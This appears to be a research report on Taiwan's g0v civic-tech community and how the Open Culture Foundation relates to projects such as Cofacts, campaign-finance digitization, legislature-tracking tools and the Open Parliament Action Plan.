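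The Ministry of Digital Affairs' call for applicants, *數位發展部「115年全國公民科技試驗場域推廣案-Civic Action Hub 公民科技協力場」開發團隊及創意生力軍招募* (2026), offered four teams vouchers worth NT$300,000 each, the same as the smallest Jothon grant in 2019. The teams had to test their work with a city or county government and follow a standard for public code. Such conditions can affect what people build even without censorship, because a team that wanted to expose a county's wasteful contracts would have trouble finding a county to test with.

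The Jothon's grants gave applicants more freedom, even though companies paid for them. The themes were broad, the proposals were public and the results belonged to everyone. There is no evidence that a sponsor influenced an award, although the lack of information about the judges makes this hard to check. The greater danger was that the companies would stop paying for reasons unrelated to the projects, which could end the scheme.

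Small gifts carry the least risk of interference, because a donor who gives NT$530 a month can hardly demand anything in return. But they bring in too little to replace the grants, and sometimes they come from very few people. Of the NT$10,000 that participants shared out in May 2025, NT$7,000 came from chewei, who chaired the Jothon's committee at the end of 2023.

Low costs have so far protected g0v's independence better than any particular kind of donor has. A group that needs NT$30,000 for a hackathon can turn down a sponsor it dislikes and ask its members to bring lunch. Refusing money is harder when rent is due every month, so there is reason to hesitate over the Taipei room even if the Jothon can afford it.

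## What OCF's support meant for individual projects

People who call a g0v project "supported by OCF" can mean four different things:

| Tie to OCF | What the project gets | What OCF does |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated account | A way to receive donations and pay bills | Holds the money and takes legal responsibility for it |
| Civic Tech Prototype Grant | A fixed sum for a limited time | Holds money that the Jothon has raised |
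| Joint work | Staff time, research or events | Takes part in the work |
| Shared community | Contacts and ideas | Nothing in particular |

A project can have several of these ties at once, and can lose one while keeping others. vTaiwan told a British funder that it handled money through OCF, which suggests it had an account with the foundation. The g0v name alone is evidence only that a project shares a community with OCF. Anyone can start a g0v project without asking OCF, and some of the best-known projects are older than the foundation.

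### Cofacts

Cofacts, a fact-checking service, has the best-documented ties to OCF. Volunteers started it in 2016 to deal with false messages on LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app. Rumours on LINE spread through closed chats, so outsiders cannot attach a warning to a message or study the account that sent it, as Taiwan Insight's *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* (2022) explains.

A user adds the Cofacts chatbot as a contact on LINE and forwards a suspicious message to it. The chatbot compares the message with those in a public database. If it finds a match, it sends back volunteers' replies. If it doesn't, the user can submit the message for volunteers to check, and anyone who forwards the same message later will get the volunteers' answer.

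Cofacts' software has to turn images and videos into text before it can compare them. It uses Google's AI model Gemini for these transcripts, according to the volunteers' chat log, g0v's *#cofacts* (2026). On 18 January 2026 a maintainer noticed that images and videos had had no transcripts since the start of the month, so the matching was probably broken. The maintainer had accidentally changed a few variable names while copying a settings file, and fixed them that afternoon. Two days earlier, the main server had run out of memory and stopped responding for about ten minutes. A fiscal host can pay the server bill, but it can't do much about faults like these, because Cofacts depends on a few people who know the system and have time to fix it.

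Anyone who registers with Cofacts can write a reply, anonymously if they wish. Chen (2026) explains in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* that Cofacts doesn't check volunteers' qualifications. It encourages but doesn't require them to cite sources, and other users tend to rate well-sourced replies higher. Several replies to one message can appear side by side, ranked by users' feedback. Readers can mark a reply as unhelpful, explain why they disagree, or write a competing one.

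This system makes a bad reply easy to challenge, but someone still has to notice it. If a message has one careless reply and no ratings, the answer is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Chen recognizes that Cofacts cannot guarantee accuracy, and suggests that the public search for truth has democratic value in itself. That may be true for the volunteers, but a user checking whether a message from the bank is fraudulent mainly needs the right answer.

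Cofacts also uses AI to give users something to read before a volunteer replies. In one case, a user submitted an apparent PayPal notice asking a "foundation" to help verify a customer's account. No volunteer had replied yet, but Cofacts had posted an automated analysis, labelled as preliminary, pointing out that the notice did not name the foundation, explain how to verify the account or give any official contact details. The volunteers are developing a tool called cofacts.ai. According to Chen, Cofacts had no built-in way to detect doctored or AI-generated images as of early 2026.

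Cofacts has far more readers than volunteers who answer messages. In one month of 2023, more than 500,000 people found its website and over 57,000 used the chatbot, according to Code for All's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023). 劉 and 姜 put the website's traffic at more than ten million visits a year in 2024. But only about 12 volunteers answered messages in a typical week, according to the service's own statistics from April 2025, which Chen cites. About 210 users sent in 250 new messages a week, or roughly 21 for each active volunteer.

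The number of new messages seems to have fallen, though the reason is unclear. An undated Rights CoLab profile gives a weekly average of more than 650, and its other totals match those Taiwan Insight published in October 2022. Cofacts' own figures also leave out people who reach its open data through other services, which Cofacts says include chatbots by the security company Trend Micro and the caller-identification company Gogolook. A separate team in Thailand has run its own version of the Cofacts software since 2019.

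Cofacts has no advertising or subscriptions. It relies on small recurring donations, occasional grants and unpaid work. It sometimes gives outstanding contributors modest rewards or pays their travel costs. No figure for its total income has been found.

One of those grants came from g0v's civic-tech scheme. In *CoFacts*, a 2018 conference talk, Wu credited the grant with supporting a team that grew to 400 volunteer editors within eight months. The amount and the round are unknown. The grant shows that the Jothon's scheme backed Cofacts, but not that OCF chose to back it.

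Rights CoLab reports that OCF also played a more direct role by handling crowdfunding for Cofacts, so that individuals could pay for volunteer meetups, media-literacy classes and running costs. OCF probably kept a dedicated account for the project, although the profile doesn't use that term. There is also some evidence of joint work, since the conference programme listed the speaker, Wu Min Hsuan, under both OCF and g0v, but it is unclear whether he promoted Cofacts as part of his OCF job or in his free time.

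The arrangement may have changed since then, because in 2023 the Cofacts core team set up a legal body, the Taiwan Facts & Technology Association, to make fundraising easier. Chen reports this but also writes that Cofacts is not a legal entity and therefore cannot be bought. Both can be true if the association serves a community that remains informal, much as OCF serves the Jothon. Cofacts would then have registered a body for one project, which g0v has avoided doing for the wider community. It is not known whether donations now go to the association, to OCF or to both.

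### The budget visualization

OCF had no part in creating g0v's first project, the budget site, because the foundation did not exist until 20 months later. Four developers built the site at a contest, provoked by a 40-second government advertisement. So many viewers had reported the advertisement on YouTube that the automated system classed it as a scam and suspended the government's channel for two days. The advertisement went back online on the eve of the contest.

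The four developers drew each agency's budget as an interactive shape sized by its share of spending. Visitors could compare agencies at a glance and rate how useful each item was. In their two-minute presentation, the developers argued that citizens should be able to strike out useless spending, such as a certain advertisement. Tang writes that the site then moved to budget.g0v.tw.

劉 and 姜 include the site among the projects in which g0v participants turned bulky paper budgets and gazettes into data that a computer can analyse. The data was arguably more useful than the ratings. A visitor can see from a shape that a ministry spends a great deal, but needs to know what the ministry bought before judging whether the money was wasted. With the data, a journalist can at least compare one year's budget with the next.

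Chia-liang Kao, one of the four, later became a director of OCF, but that isn't evidence that OCF paid for or hosted the site. No record has been found of OCF hosting or funding a later budget tool either, or of a Civic Tech Prototype Grant for one.

### Campaign finance

In Taiwan, candidates report their donations and spending to the Control Yuan, the state watchdog. It used to refuse to release the reports digitally, so people could read them on paper but could not easily search them for a company that had given to several candidates.

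g0v participants scanned paper copies and split the pages into small images. They put these online and asked internet users to type what they saw. Someone might get a picture of a single donor's name or a sum of money, and could help for a minute without learning anything about accounting. Software then put the answers together as a dataset that anyone could download. The volunteers converted more than a thousand pages in this way, according to 劉 and 姜. No accuracy rate has been found.

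The 2022 article *拼裝公民科技* ("Assembling Civic Technologies") locates the project's political significance in the shared work of opening up the data rather than in the facts it contained. This helps explain why thousands of small, dull tasks could feel like a protest. Accuracy still matters to anyone using the data, since a misread digit could make an ordinary donation look scandalous.

The law changed after the volunteers had published their data. In November 2017 Taiwan's cabinet approved a draft amendment to the Political Donations Act, which it said would make disclosure more transparent. The Control Yuan now publishes the accounts in an online database that people can query. If a candidate files on paper, Control Yuan staff type in the figures, as volunteers once did.

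劉 and 姜 credit the project with prompting the amendment. This is plausible because the volunteers had shown that the data could be published and that many people wanted them. However, 劉 and 姜 cite a news report on the cabinet's decision, which shows when the cabinet made it but not why. Stronger evidence would be a minister or legislator naming the project as a reason, or drafts that changed in response to it. Journalists and other transparency campaigners may have had as much influence.

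The reform also left voters waiting up to nine months after an election to learn who paid for a campaign. Candidates have three months to file their accounts, and the Control Yuan publishes them six months after that. In 2024 Wang (王向榮), who started the g0v project, proposed several remedies in *OGP: 政治獻金再透明化*, a submission for the government's next open-government plan. Candidates with more than NT$200,000 passing through their accounts would have to file electronically. They would report large sums, for example NT$100,000, within 20 days, and the Control Yuan would publish them within 48 hours. Wang also suggested letting candidates publish early and letting payment companies send donation records straight to the official system.

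The Ministry of the Interior objected, saying that more than 70% of candidates and parties already filed electronically and that the share was rising. Its main concern was that if the authorities published donations before candidates had finished checking them, an opponent could arrange an illegal gift to embarrass a candidate. Candidates must check whether each donation is legal and return the money or hand it to the state if it isn't. Foreign donors and companies with large government contracts, for instance, are not allowed to donate.

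This is a serious objection to publishing donations within days. It is a much weaker objection to publishing large expenses early, because nobody can plant those in a candidate's accounts. It also doesn't rule out voluntary publication, since a candidate could finish the checks first. The ministry mostly responded to that option by saying that the system belonged to the Control Yuan.

In September 2024 the ministry asked the committee drafting the plan to drop the proposal. The chair replied that the ministry could not withdraw a proposal it had not made. Several civil society members wanted to take the proposal to the next stage of consultation, and nobody on the committee objected. It is not known whether the proposal became a commitment.

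No record has been found of an OCF account, a grant or OCF staff time for the campaign finance project. The foundation did work in the same field, and in 2017 it published a report by 李梅君 and 曾柏瑜 on open government in Taiwan between 2014 and 2016, but that work does not show that it supported the project.

### Tools for following the legislature

g0v participants began work on the legislature in November 2012, and about 40 people had joined by the end of 2013. The legislature already published a lot. Its bills, minutes, agendas and gazettes were spread over four online systems as Word files, PDFs and web pages. A patient reader could find a bill there, but a program could not easily trace it from proposal to vote.

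The team first built a reader for the official gazette, then added an overview of votes and a tool that showed competing versions of a bill side by side. Many people shared its comparison table in December 2013, when a bill on same-sex marriage was in the news.

Video was harder because the official recordings played only in Internet Explorer. The legislature could also delete them after three years. From August 2013 the team worked with Citizen Congress Watch, a group that monitors legislators, to convert the recordings automatically and upload them to the group's YouTube channel. In November the participants added a site where viewers could discuss the proceedings and throw virtual shoes or flowers at the speakers. Tang reports that it had tens of thousands of viewers within a week. By the end of the year the team had combined its tools into one site, 國會大代誌 ("Congress Matters").

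All of this happened before OCF was founded, and no later account or grant for the site has been found. The site's documented partner was Citizen Congress Watch, which provided a channel where the videos could stay.

OCF came closer to this kind of work in 2024, when a team in the open-source AI programme worked with legislators' speeches. OCF may also have done the employment paperwork for the person who worked on the Jothon's parliament hackathon. It is not known who paid for that event or what its participants built.

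### The Open Parliament Action Plan

The Open Parliament Action Plan was meant to change what the legislature published, because outside tools can only rearrange what it chooses to release. Legislators, officials and civic groups were to write the commitments together. The plan followed the principles of the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civic groups that promotes such plans.

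The legislature first consulted groups that had experience with the partnership or had monitored parliament for years. The first committee had 25 members: seven from the legislature, 12 from civil society, and six recruited through an open call. It met every two weeks. After at least 21 meetings, two rounds of drafting and two public consultations, it adopted 20 commitments under five themes for 2021 to 2024. vTaiwan ran an online forum for the consultation in 2020.

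劉 and 姜 describe how Citizen Congress Watch and the legislature worked together on a new website for the legislature's proceedings. Citizen Congress Watch drew on its years of monitoring to suggest which data the legislature could organize and release, and officials checked whether the law allowed it. The site is a more lasting gain than a volunteer's copy of the same records because the legislature's own staff have to maintain it.

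OCF helped explain the plan to the public with an August 2020 article on its website about how an open parliament could give society more access to the legislature. The article shows that OCF took an early interest, but not that it shaped the commitments. No membership list has been found to settle whether OCF had a seat on the committee, and there is no sign that it held money for the plan.

The plan was vulnerable because nobody could compel the legislature to continue it. Taiwan is not a formal member of the Open Government Partnership, so the partnership's standards do not bind the legislature, and civic groups could not cite membership to put pressure on politicians. A second plan depended on the speaker and on legislators' willingness to take part, but legislators had become passive in the later stages of the first, when the work was mostly tracking commitments and attracted little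 publicity. Growing polarization also made it harder to bring them together. When 劉 and 姜 reported in December 2024, the first plan was ending and the legislature's participation in another was uncertain. No record of a second plan has been found.
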